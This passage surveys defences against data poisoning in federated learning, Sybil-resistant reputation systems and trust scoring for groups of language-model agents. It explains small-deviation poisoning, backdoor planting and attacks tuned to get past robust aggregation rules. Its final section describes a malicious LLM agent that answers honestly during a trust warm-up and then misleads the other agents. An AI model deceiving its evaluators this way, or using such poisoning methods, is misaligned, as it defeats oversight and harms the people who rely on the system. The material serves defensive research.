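*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly changed version of Krum that works whenever f is below m/2. It bounds the squared error by

6(1 + f/(m − 2f))

times the variance of the honest updates. With 50 contributors and 10 attackers, that is eight times the variance. The multiplier is still six with no attackers at all, whereas a plain average of honest updates would have no such error.

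MultiKrum averages several low-scoring updates, so it wastes less honest data than Krum. Engineers often preferred it because it worked better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof that it is robust. The paper's bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic conditions.

In large models, Krum can also miss a large error in a single coefficient. Suppose a model has a million coefficients, and each honest update differs from the honest average by about 0.01 on each of them. Two honest updates are then about 14 units apart. A false update that matches the honest average except for an error of 10 on one coefficient, a thousand times the normal deviation, is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another.

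Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this by combining both approaches. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes Bulyan as using Krum repeatedly to select m − 2f of the m updates, then taking a trimmed mean of each coefficient. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors to tolerate f dishonest ones, so fewer than a quarter can be dishonest.

An attacker who can alter parts of many updates can also defeat Krum by corrupting a different coefficient in every update, which leaves no clean update to choose. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of the updates whole can withstand this attack.

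### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and it need not be one of them. Using squared distances instead would give the ordinary mean.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, show that the geometric median limits the error that poisoned updates can cause. If 80 per cent of the updates lie within a distance r of the true value, the geometric median lies within 2.7r of it, wherever the other updates are. If only 60 per cent do, the limit is 6r.

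The geometric median of means divides the contributors into groups, averages the updates within each group, and takes the geometric median of those averages. With 100 contributors and 10 attackers, the server could form 25 groups of four. The attackers can spoil at most 10 groups, so at least 15, a majority, stay clean. Averaging within groups reduces the noise in honest updates, but using larger groups leaves fewer of them, so the attackers can spoil a larger share.

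The three approaches require different assumptions. In the table, N = nm is the total number of records. The bounds for the medians and the trimmed mean apply to the final coefficients, while Krum's applies to a single update.

| Rule | Dishonest contributors | Error bound | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each coefficient | Somewhat under half | α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n | Honest values not too skewed |
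| Trimmed mean of each coefficient | α ≤ β < 1/2 | α/√n + 1/√(nm) | Extreme honest values very rare |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < m | ηs | Honest error small compared with the gradient |
| Geometric median of group averages | Somewhat under half | √(df/N) if f ≥ 1 | Enough records in each group |

### Small lies that add up

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that attackers can do more damage with modest updates than with the extreme ones that designers of robust aggregation rules expected.

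Suppose 24 of 50 contributors are dishonest. They need 26 for a majority, so they look for a value that two honest contributors are likely to exceed by chance. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of them, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average. For each coefficient, the attackers all send the value at that threshold. Together with the two honest contributors above it, they form a majority, and their value becomes the median. The attackers can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data, so they don't need to see anyone else's.

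The same updates get past Krum. If the two attackers among the seven contributors above send 1.2 instead of 5, they match one honest contributor. All three then have such close neighbours that they score 0.01 each, and Krum, which picks the lowest score, returns 1.2. Dropping the two highest and two lowest numbers gives a trimmed mean of 1.1. The plain mean is 1.06, the closest of the three to the honest average of 1.0.

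Baruch and colleagues found the same order in real training. They had 51 contributors train a model with about a million coefficients to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one test, about 20 per cent of the contributors shifted every coefficient by one standard deviation. In another, 12 contributors made much smaller changes to plant a backdoor, so that the model assigned any picture with a bright square in one corner to a chosen class.

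| Rule | Accuracy lost, as a share of the original | Pictures with the square put in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The model was right 59.6 per cent of the time without an attack, but only about 20 per cent of the time under attack with Krum. Even with 5 per cent of contributors dishonest, accuracy under Krum dropped by a third. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the false updates with all the honest ones, but one contributor can still wreck it with a single huge update. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know the server's rule could assign one contributor to do this and have the others send updates that deviate only slightly.

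The backdoor is the more worrying result for a reputation model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only to between 52 and 56 per cent under the three robust rules, and whoever runs the server might attribute that to a hard task. In a fraud model, the trigger could be an unusual combination of account features instead of a bright square, and any seller with that combination would look safe.

Attackers can hide within the disagreement among honest contributors. The same kind of attack did much less harm on handwritten digits, where honest machines quickly agree. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack works if the variance among honest updates is high enough.

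### Why the rules need a memory

All the rules so far are applied to each round separately, so an attacker can exploit them by adding a small bias in the same direction every round. Suppose 20 honest contributors make random errors of about one unit each, and the attacker shifts the combined update by 0.1 units per round. In a single round, the error in the honest average is about 0.22 units, which hides the shift. Over 100 rounds, the honest errors largely cancel, leaving a total of about 2.2 units, while the attacker's shifts add up to 10.

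A learning model does pull back as it drifts from its best coefficients, so it usually settles at a lasting error instead of drifting forever. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule without memory can always avoid this. There are learning problems on which the model's loss stays above its minimum by an amount of at least the order of

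ασ²/μ,

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the model back. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. None of them keeps track of who sent which update, so a contributor who is slightly too high every time looks the same as a series of different contributors who are each too high once.

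These rules can also fail without any attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes made up 75 per cent of the data. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model's accuracy never rose above 75 per cent, because these rules treated updates about the rarer digits as outliers and the model learned only the two most common. The trimmed mean did not have this limit. A fraud model that uses Krum to combine updates could similarly fail to learn about an uncommon kind of fraud, even if every contributor reported it honestly.

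### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose two changes. The first is momentum, which means that each contributor sends a running average of its gradients:

average ← λ × average + (1 − λ) × new gradient.

The number λ is a forgetting factor, like the one in the beta score. Random errors partly cancel in the running average, but a constant bias does not. Honest contributors' errors shrink to about 23 per cent of their original size at λ = 0.9, and to about 7 per cent at λ = 0.99. If an attacker is always one standard deviation too high, its running average ends up more than four of the new, smaller standard deviations above the honest average at λ = 0.9, and about 14 above it at λ = 0.99. Attackers can send something other than a true running average, but to stay hidden they now have to keep within a much narrower range.

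The second change, centred clipping, applies the clipped mean to whole updates. The server starts from a reference v, normally the combined update from the previous round, and calculates

v ← v + (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is contributor i's update and ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from the reference. An update within distance τ counts in full. The rule shortens the difference of a more distant one to length τ and keeps its direction. Each attacker can therefore pull the result by at most τ/m, and a tenth of the contributors can pull it by at most 0.1τ per step. Rare honest updates still count, so centred clipping didn't have the 75 per cent limit in the digits test. It also takes far less computing than Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

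Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules with 25 contributors who trained a model on small photographs. Five contributors were dishonest in three of the four attacks, and 11 were in the fourth. The attacks included Baruch's small deviations. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests. Without momentum, centred clipping also lost much accuracy to Baruch's attack.

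The theoretical guarantee for centred clipping is weaker than these results. The proof covers at most 10 per cent dishonest contributors, fewer than in any of these tests. Once the clipping has settled, the proof limits the squared error only to 4,000αρ², where ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. With 10 per cent dishonest contributors (α = 0.1), that allows an error of 20ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants. Their tests used attacks from earlier papers, so they don't show how centred clipping would hold up against an attack designed for it.

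Memory also works only if attackers keep the same identity. If a different set of contributors can lie in each round, the lower bound for rules without memory also applies to rules with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with proof of identity. An open marketplace that allows whitewashing doesn't meet the fixed-identity condition.

### The error that honest disagreement leaves

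When 90 customers rate a seller 80 and ten rate it 100, the honest average depends on who the ten are. It is 80 if they are attackers and 82 if they are honest customers who got unusually good service. The ratings are identical in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. Answering 81 minimises the worst-case error, but it is wrong by one point either way. If the ten ratings had been 90, the possible averages would be 80 and 81, and the smallest worst-case error would be half a point.

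Karimireddy and colleagues state that no aggregation rule can always keep its squared error below the order of αρ², even if honest updates are independent and come from a common source. Here α is the dishonest share of contributors and ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates, so if a tenth of the contributors are dishonest, the unavoidable error can be roughly a third of that distance. Adding contributors doesn't lower this floor if the dishonest share stays the same, but a stronger assumption about honest behaviour does. Yin's bound shrinks in proportion to α instead of √α because Yin assumes that extreme values are rare among honest updates.

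Honest contributors' updates differ for two reasons. One is noise from small samples, which momentum or more records per contributor can reduce. The other is that contributors may see quite different kinds of fraud, as a marketplace for antiques and one for phone chargers might, and more data will not remove this difference. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), when honest updates form separate clusters, the geometric median can fall between them at a point that represents none of them, and Krum is also sensitive to how spread out the updates are.

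Momentum may even make lasting differences stand out more. An honest marketplace with unusual customers deviates in the same direction every round, as a patient attacker does. Karimireddy and colleagues assume in their proofs that all honest contributors draw on the same data, and describe handling contributors with different data as an open challenge.

### Recent tests against adaptive attackers

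Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds weaknesses in the older rules. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack that places each false update where Krum's distance calculation is likely to favour it. The paper concludes that distance-based rules remain vulnerable to attackers who optimise against the selection rule. *XFED* (2026) describes PoisonedFL, an attack that keeps its false updates consistent over many rounds. The attacker needs only the models that the server sends to every contributor, and no information about honest contributors' data or updates.

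*EnCAgg* (2026) compares several rules under an adaptive attack. Its own method groups updates by similarity, and the attack tries to hide false updates from that grouping. The accuracy figures, in per cent, appear to be:

| Rule | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.47 | 73.11 |
| Krum | 94.65 | 69.71 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.13 | 73.97 |
| EnCAgg | 97.51 | 94.67 |

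With 10 per cent malicious contributors, the trimmed mean was less than a point better than plain averaging, and Krum was slightly worse. These results are weak evidence of how the older rules would perform against an attack aimed at them, because the attacker adapted to EnCAgg's grouping and not to trimming or Krum. With 60 per cent malicious contributors, the older rules offer no guarantee. A method that works at that level must recognise honest updates by something other than their number, and an attacker who learned what that was could try to imitate it.

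*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that with four contributors, the median and a 25 per cent trimmed mean are identical, since both average the two middle values. Krum can still run with four, but its formal guarantee needs at least five contributors to cover a single attacker. The guarantee therefore wouldn't apply to a panel of four AI agents that rate one another's work.

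Comparisons may also overstate how well the older rules perform. Krum and the trimmed mean take the expected number of attackers as an input, and *PoCQ* (2026) gave them the true number when it used them as benchmarks. A real platform has to guess. Trimming too little lets false values through, while trimming too much discards honest reports that the platform could have learned from.

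## Limiting how far any one source can move a score

Filters and trimmed means treat each account as a separate source, so a person with eighty accounts has eighty times the influence of a person with one. Other defences tie influence to something a new account lacks, such as the trust of particular participants, a record of useful predictions, or money paid to other people.

### Trust from chosen participants

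EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from each participant's own experience. Participant i subtracts its bad dealings with each other participant j from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of i's results to get c_ij, the share of i's trust that goes to j. These shares add up to one, so a participant who praises a thousand others gives each of them very little.

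The network turns the shares into a single score t_j for each participant by repeating

t_j ← (1 − a) · Σᵢ c_ij t_i + a · p_j

until the scores settle. The sum means that everyone passes on their own score to the people they trust, so praise from a trusted participant is worth more. The last term returns a fixed share a of all trust to a short list of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. With ten of them, p_j is 1/10 for each and zero for everybody else. All the scores together add up to one.

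The pre-trusted peers limit how much trust accounts can gain by praising each other. Suppose M and a second account S, both run by the same person, give all their trust to each other, and honest participants pass 0.02 of the network's trust to M in each round. If a were zero, the pair would keep gaining trust because none would leave. With a = 0.2, a fifth of the pair's trust goes back to the pre-trusted peers each round, and the pair's total settles at 0.02 × 0.8/0.2, or 0.08. Adding a thousand more Sybil accounts to the group would not change that total, because they attract no trust from outside.

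Self-promotion still works, but only to a limited extent. M scores 0.044 when S returns its trust, nearly three times the 0.016 it would score if it trusted honest participants instead (ignoring any trust that came back to it). *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) accordingly lists EigenTrust as limited by its pre-trusted peers but not immune to Sybil accounts.

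The protection also depends on which peers are pre-trusted. If the network pre-trusted every account, an attacker who owned 900 of 1,000 accounts could keep at least 90 per cent of the trust. An attacker who took over one real pre-trusted peer could send that peer's trust directly to the ring.

EigenTrust did badly against the automated attacks of Güneş and colleagues, which often used false self-praise. But their attacker controlled existing witnesses, so the result applies more to corrupted insiders than to invented accounts, and EigenTrust gives insiders a lot of influence.

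### Why a score has to start somewhere

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, though some asymmetric ones are, as Traupman and Prost both report. Symmetric functions, which are a large class, use only the pattern of ratings, so giving every account a new name would leave the scores unchanged.

An attacker can open as many accounts as the network already has and make them rate one another exactly as the real participants do. The network then consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function gives the attacker's copy of the best-rated seller the same score as the real one.

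An asymmetric function avoids this by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the person who wants the score. One way is to treat each relationship as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust in it. A seller's score is then the maximum flow, the most that the pipes can carry from the buyer to the seller. If honest participants have extended trust worth 20 to an attacker's accounts, no more than 20 can reach any of them, whatever pipes the attacker builds between those accounts, and a second account can't increase the flow to the first.

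A starting point alone isn't enough, as M's gain under EigenTrust shows. It also means that two buyers may see different scores for the same seller, and that a buyer with no relationships sees no score.

Researchers still disagree about how far systems in which participants do work for one another can resist Sybil attacks. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that mechanisms with three particular properties cannot prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that this does not hold under stricter definitions of the attacker's gain, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks.

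### Influence earned by better predictions

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter that predicts how much one user, the target, will like each item. Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each can change the prediction. When the target later rates the item, the system calculates whether each rater's change made the prediction better or worse. This defence needs no trusted starting group and makes no assumption about how many raters are honest.

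Every rater starts with a small credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate from them. The credit rises when the rater's ratings change scores in a helpful way and falls when the change is harmful. Before accepting a new rating, the system limits its effect so that the worst possible damage does not exceed the rater's current credit.

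Suppose predictions run from 0 to 1, the error is the squared difference from the target's own rating, n is 1,000 and c is 1. A new rater has a credit of 0.001. The prediction for an item is 0.5, and the rater wants to raise it to 1. Raising it by δ would increase the error by δ + δ² if the target rated the item 0, so the system allows a rise of only about 0.001. If the target rates the item 1, the error falls by about 0.001 and the rater's credit roughly doubles.

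A rater who keeps being right about items like this has a credit of 0.79 after eleven ratings. Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 1 can do at most 0.75 of damage, which is less than that credit, so the twelfth rating counts in full. A rater who guesses at random loses credit on average, because moving the prediction by δ from 0.5 gains δ − δ² when right and loses δ + δ² when wrong. A rater who copies the current prediction gains no credit.

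No account's damage can exceed its contribution by more than c/n, so all n accounts together can do at most c of net damage to the target's predictions. With c = 1, that limit equals the damage from one prediction that is as wrong as possible.

The bound applies only to net damage, so an attacker in the example could earn 0.79 of credit on eleven obscure items and use it all on one false rating of a product it sells. The limiter would count almost no net damage, because the earlier predictions had improved, but the target might still buy the product. The bound also covers only the immediate change to a prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can work out how a rating will distort later predictions, and they left this problem for future work.

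### What honest raters lose

The limiter also holds back honest newcomers, since it can't know yet that they are honest. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each genuine rater is at most of the order of

log(n/c).

The number of ratings a rater needs to reach full influence grows only logarithmically with the number of fake accounts the system must withstand. If the system in the example had to withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the perfect rater would need 21 ratings instead of 11. A real rater, who is sometimes wrong, would need more.

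Resnick and Sami also prove that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. After a few ratings, a lucky guesser looks the same as someone with good judgement, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the good rater's. A recommender can therefore be safe against a fixed number of fake accounts, even a million, but to be safe against an unlimited number it would have to discard all the information from genuine raters.

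Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) proposes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, and limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users, and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a system.

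### Payments as evidence

The influence limiter works only if the target rates many items after receiving recommendations. AI agents that buy services from one another leave few ratings, but many pay on public blockchains. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers using only those payment records.

Anduin starts with the sellers a buyer has already paid and finds their other customers. Any new seller those customers have paid becomes a candidate. Each payment relationship has a capacity equal to the total paid through it in the last 90 days. In the strictest version, a candidate's score is the maximum flow from the buyer, through a known seller and a fellow customer, to the candidate.

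Suppose a buyer has paid a known seller $4. Two other customers have paid both that seller and a candidate. One paid each of them $8, and the other paid each $1. The links through these two customers could carry $9 to the candidate, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the candidate scores 4.

A cut is a set of pipes that every route from the buyer to a candidate must cross, so the flow can't exceed their combined capacity. The buyer's own payments form a cut. If they total $4, no candidate can score above 4, and nobody else can raise that limit because only the buyer can make payments from the buyer's account.

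The payments from fellow customers to the buyer's known sellers form another cut, which determines what an attack costs. An attacker who moves money between its own accounts loses only the transaction fees. But to appear on a route, a fake customer has to pay the buyer's known sellers, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent candidate's score can't exceed the amount its owner has paid to those sellers. A score of 4 therefore costs at least $4, however many accounts the owner uses.

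### Looser versions, and a test on real payments

The strict rule protects well, but it ranks candidates poorly because many of them reach the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending. This produced ties for 78 per cent of the buyers tested, so Ramji and colleagues tried two looser rules.

The summed rule gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the buyer's capacity. In the example, the first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, so the candidate scores 5. The amplified rule multiplies the capacity from the buyer to each known seller by the number of fellow customers who have paid both that seller and the candidate. In the example, this gives a capacity of 8, and the first customer can use all of it, so the candidate scores 8. Both rules let a score exceed the limit set by the buyer's spending, but an attacker still has to pay honest sellers at least a dollar for each dollar of score.

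The data came from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service in the same request that calls it. They cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers. The payments totalled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings as of 21 June, then checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They could do this for 813 buyers, who had an average of 381 candidates each. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to reach first place, or the top 25, on all 813 lists. The table compares the three flow rules with three simple counts:

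| Ranking by | Next new seller in first place | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

A shop can defeat the second rule for the price of a single transaction by using a fake customer to make a tiny payment to a known seller and a huge one to the shop itself. Counting fellow customers predicts slightly better than amplified flow but costs only a twenty-third as much to manipulate. Ranking by the number of buyers appears expensive to attack only at the top, where the most popular seller is far ahead of the rest.

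The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Ramji and colleagues stress a best accuracy of 23.6 per cent, but that comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each amount, and they give no attack cost for it. The table uses dollars plus fees for all the flow rules.

An attacker who chooses its victims pays much less. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching first place on that buyer's list cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that amount. The attack would pay for itself if a fraudulent seller captured even 3 per cent of that buyer's spending for another 90 days. Under the count of fellow customers, first place cost $1.86.

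### What the payment records leave out

Anduin predicts what a buyer will purchase, not which sellers are good. The records don't show whether a service worked, so Anduin treats a cheated customer's payment as a recommendation to others, just as it does a satisfied customer's. The proof of the cost bound also assumes that a fraudulent candidate has no honest customers, so it doesn't cover a seller that trades honestly for a month and then starts cheating.

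The proof also assumes that an attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a crooked seller. The seller's owner opens a thousand accounts, and each pays $4 to the crooked seller and $4 to a new shop with the same owner. The owner gets the money back each time and can reuse it, so the only expense is about $34 in fees. The new shop scores 4,000 under the summed and amplified rules but 4 under maximum flow, because the buyer's own payment still limits the flow. The strict maximum-flow rule therefore limits the damage from a crooked known seller much better than the two rules that rank well. With a median payment of one cent, it isn't hard for a crook to become a known seller.

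The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days. The result may not apply to people who buy once and leave.

Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, a digital dollar. Most x402 payments use USDC, so Circle has a commercial interest in ratings based on such payments. Anyone can check the published formulas and proofs, but no outside group appears to have repeated the measurements.

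### A limit on the money at risk

A maximum-flow score limits each account separately. If an attacker has ten shops behind the same trust links, all ten can have the full score, and a buyer could lose money to each of them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) deals with this by using up the links' capacity as payments go through.

AgentValve is a payment system for AI agents, so its limit applies to dollars instead of ranks. A buyer can pay a seller only if a route of trust between them has enough spare capacity for the payment. The software reserves that capacity when the payment goes through. If the buyer later reports good service, the software releases the reservation and adds direct trust from the buyer to the seller equal to the payment. A neutral report only releases the reservation, and a bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity.

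In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two honest agents have each extended trust worth 10 to an attacker's group. Honest agents can then have at most 20 in total at risk with the group at any one time, even if its members have given one another trust worth 1,000. In their simulations with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, this limit did not change, whereas limits based on total praise rose in proportion to the number of accounts. The proof already implies this result, so the simulations confirm only that the software follows the rule.

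An attacker could also pose as a buyer and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. It must first pay honest sellers and report good service. If routes can have at most six links, each dollar paid lets the attacker destroy at most $5 of that trust. The attacker may get something useful for its money, so its real loss could be smaller than the amount it pays.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their method limits losses at any one moment but doesn't cap the total over time. Suppose a dishonest seller has $100 of incoming trust and cheats its buyers out of that amount. If they don't notice before the feedback deadline, the system treats their silence as neutral and releases the capacity, and the seller can take another $100. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

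The limit also blocks honest trade where participants have few trust links. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. With at most six links per route and four routes per payment, 41 per cent went through. With up to ten links and eight routes, 50 per cent did, and 44 per cent could not have gone through however many links and routes were allowed. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six links each, 85 per cent of payments went through under the first setting and 100 per cent under the second. The system may therefore work much better in a mature market than in the existing one.

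Cost is another obstacle. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents in fees, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these fees.

### Several signals at once

Money is a poor measure of influence in some fields, such as scientific publishing. MagMell, Prost's design for that field, sets the score at roughly the lowest of ten signals, including recognition from independent researchers, the accuracy of a member's past reviews, and whether a reviewer took long enough to have read the paper.

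Suppose an account's signals are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. An attacker who raises the first to 1.0 increases the average from 0.63 to 0.70, but if the score is the lowest signal, it stays at 0.4. To increase that score, the attacker has to raise the weakest signal and, once it reaches 0.7, the next weakest as well. In a simplified linear model, Prost proves that either some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, or the attacker's net gain can't exceed the gap between the account's highest and lowest honest signals, which is 0.4 here.

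Taking the lowest of ten signals protects a score no better than using one signal if a single easy trick raises all ten. Prost therefore looks for signals that conflict, so that cheating to improve one worsens another. For example, a group that exchanges citations raises its citation count but also the share of its citations that are mutual.

Ranking people by their weakest signal can penalise honest people, because someone with many noisy signals will often have one that is low by chance. A researcher with nine strong signals and one weak one is ranked by the weak one. An early version of the design ranked honest accounts by noise, and most of them would have gained by starting again under a new name. Prost changed it so that signals of integrity, such as reading time, lower the score only when they are suspiciously bad.

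Prost has specified MagMell but not built it, and has tested its scoring on simulated data. In the simulations, networks of fake accounts, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once the manipulation went beyond a low level. This protection also made the scores of honest accounts match their quality less closely. The system seldom settled whether a criticism was justified, because the evidence was rarely available.

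### Who pays for the protection

All these defences make newcomers wait, pay or find a sponsor. Friedman and Resnick argued that this is unavoidable where users can easily change names, because those with bad reputations gain by returning under new names (whitewashing) unless the system distrusts every newcomer.

A refundable deposit seems fairer than a fee because honest participants get it back, but they need the money in advance, and even small amounts can be too much in these markets. A $1 deposit would exceed the total that the median AI agent with traceable income on Base had earned. An attacker with 80 accounts would have to deposit $80, which is far more than the price of 80 false ratings there but little to someone planning a $2,000 fraud. Somebody also has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and slanderers could use that process to take money from honest people.

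AgentValve charges new sellers a non-refundable entry fee that grows with the trust they want. Paying W gives a seller W of incoming trust from one of a few founding participants, whom the design assumes to be honest. A seller of one-cent services could start with a few cents, plus roughly 6 to 28 cents in Ethereum fees to register and join. A seller who wants to take $500 orders immediately has to pay $500, so a single round of fraud brings no profit. A skilled, honest seller with no savings has to start with small orders and grow through positive feedback.

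Requiring proof of payment keeps out people who have never dealt with a seller, but it also prevents users of free services from rating them. Weighting ratings by the amount paid gives richer customers more influence. Anduin could count payments instead of dollars, which would treat a hundred one-cent purchases like a hundred large ones. With that change, the amplified rule predicted slightly better in the tests, at 23.5 per cent instead of 22.8. However, an attacker could build up the same influence with tiny payments, spending little more than the transaction fees.

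Ramji and colleagues also counted the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This measure gave the best prediction of all, at 25.5 per cent, and rich customers can't accumulate days any faster than poor ones. They left it out of their cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting. The delay would stop sudden attacks, but a patient attacker can let a thousand accounts age at the same time.

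A new buyer under Anduin has made no payments, so it has no known sellers and therefore no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved sellers, which brings back the central gatekeeper that open markets try to avoid. New sellers stay invisible until somebody finds them by other means.

Prost rejects entry fees because they exclude researchers with little money. In MagMell, a full member or an institution has to vouch for each newcomer. A member who vouches stakes some of their own reputation and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a fake account or part of a ring. Members can vouch for only a few people a year, and newcomers serve a probation during which they can't vouch for anyone. This costs no money, but it favours people who already know a member. Researchers without such contacts can try to prove that they are real people or earn recognition for their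 work first.

Friedman and Resnick described another option, which is to give everyone one free identity that they can't replace. Newcomers would then need neither money nor contacts, and a cheat couldn't start again under a new identity. Standard cryptography can keep these identities anonymous, but somebody still has to check that each person gets only one. With AI agents, it isn't clear whether to count agents or owners, since one owner may have good reasons to run a hundred agents.

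## Checking, certifying and repairing a model in use

Some false reports will get past any combination of filters, robust averages and limits on influence. A platform can still test each new version of its model, delay learning from new reports, train in a way that keeps a few false reports from changing a decision, and repair the model after an attack.

### Testing each update

RONI, described earlier, tests single records against a clean reference set. Testing a whole update in the same way takes less computation. The platform adopts the new version of the model only if its accuracy on that set stays above a threshold. Otherwise it keeps the old version and investigates the latest batch of reports.

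The limit on how much accuracy a model may lose in an update should be measured against a fixed baseline. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the platform accepts any update that keeps at least 99 per cent of the previous version's accuracy. An attacker who causes the largest permitted loss each time can bring accuracy down to about 54 per cent in 50 updates. If each version must instead keep at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy, accuracy can't fall below 85.5 per cent.

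On a reference set of 500 sales, that stricter limit still permits 22 extra mistakes. If only 20 of the 500 sales involve a particular kind of fraud, an attacker can make the model approve all 20 and the model will still pass the check. A backdoor is even harder to catch, because the reference set is unlikely to contain its trigger.

### Trust warm-up

A platform can also use verified answers to set the starting weights of its raters. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested this on small groups of language models that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One malicious agent in each group received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it.

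The analysis uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula from sociology for how people in a group influence one another. Suppose each honest agent's final belief is half its own initial opinion and half a weighted average of the group's final beliefs. If the attacker never changes its opinion and has a weight of 0.2 in that average, its opinion makes up 17 per cent of every honest agent's final belief. Cutting the weight to 0.02 reduces this to 2 per cent. The formula closely matched the beliefs that most of the language models reported during their discussions.

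Abedini and colleagues compared three ways of setting the weights:

- Under warm-up, every agent first answers ten questions with known answers. Its trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent correct gives 0.64. The score then stays fixed.
- Under sparse updating, everyone starts at 0.5. The operator checks the agents' first answers on a random 20 per cent of the real questions and adjusts their scores.
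- The combined scheme starts with a warm-up and continues with the random checks.

The operator writes each agent's score next to its messages and tells the other agents to rely mainly on the scores. The table shows how often, in per cent, the attacker turned an honest agent's correct first answer into a wrong final one. It counts only questions that all the honest agents get right without an attacker.

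| Attacker | Trust scheme | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies | None | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Always lies | Sparse | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Always lies | Warm-up | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Honest in warm-up, then lies | Warm-up | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Honest in warm-up, then lies | Combined | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

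Warm-up worked well against an attacker who always lied. Sparse updating helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable.

An attacker who answered correctly during the warm-up did far more damage than an attacker in a group with no trust scores. Ten correct answers earn a trust score of 1, which is higher than the score of an honest agent who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other agents are told to follow the scores. The random checks repaired much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse under the combined scheme than with no scores.

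In this test, Abedini and colleagues assume what they call the worst case, in which the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up. The random checks examine only an agent's first answer, so they could miss an attacker who answers correctly at first and argues for the wrong answer in later rounds. The attacker in these tests did not do this. Abedini and colleagues also mention attackers who lie only about decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover.

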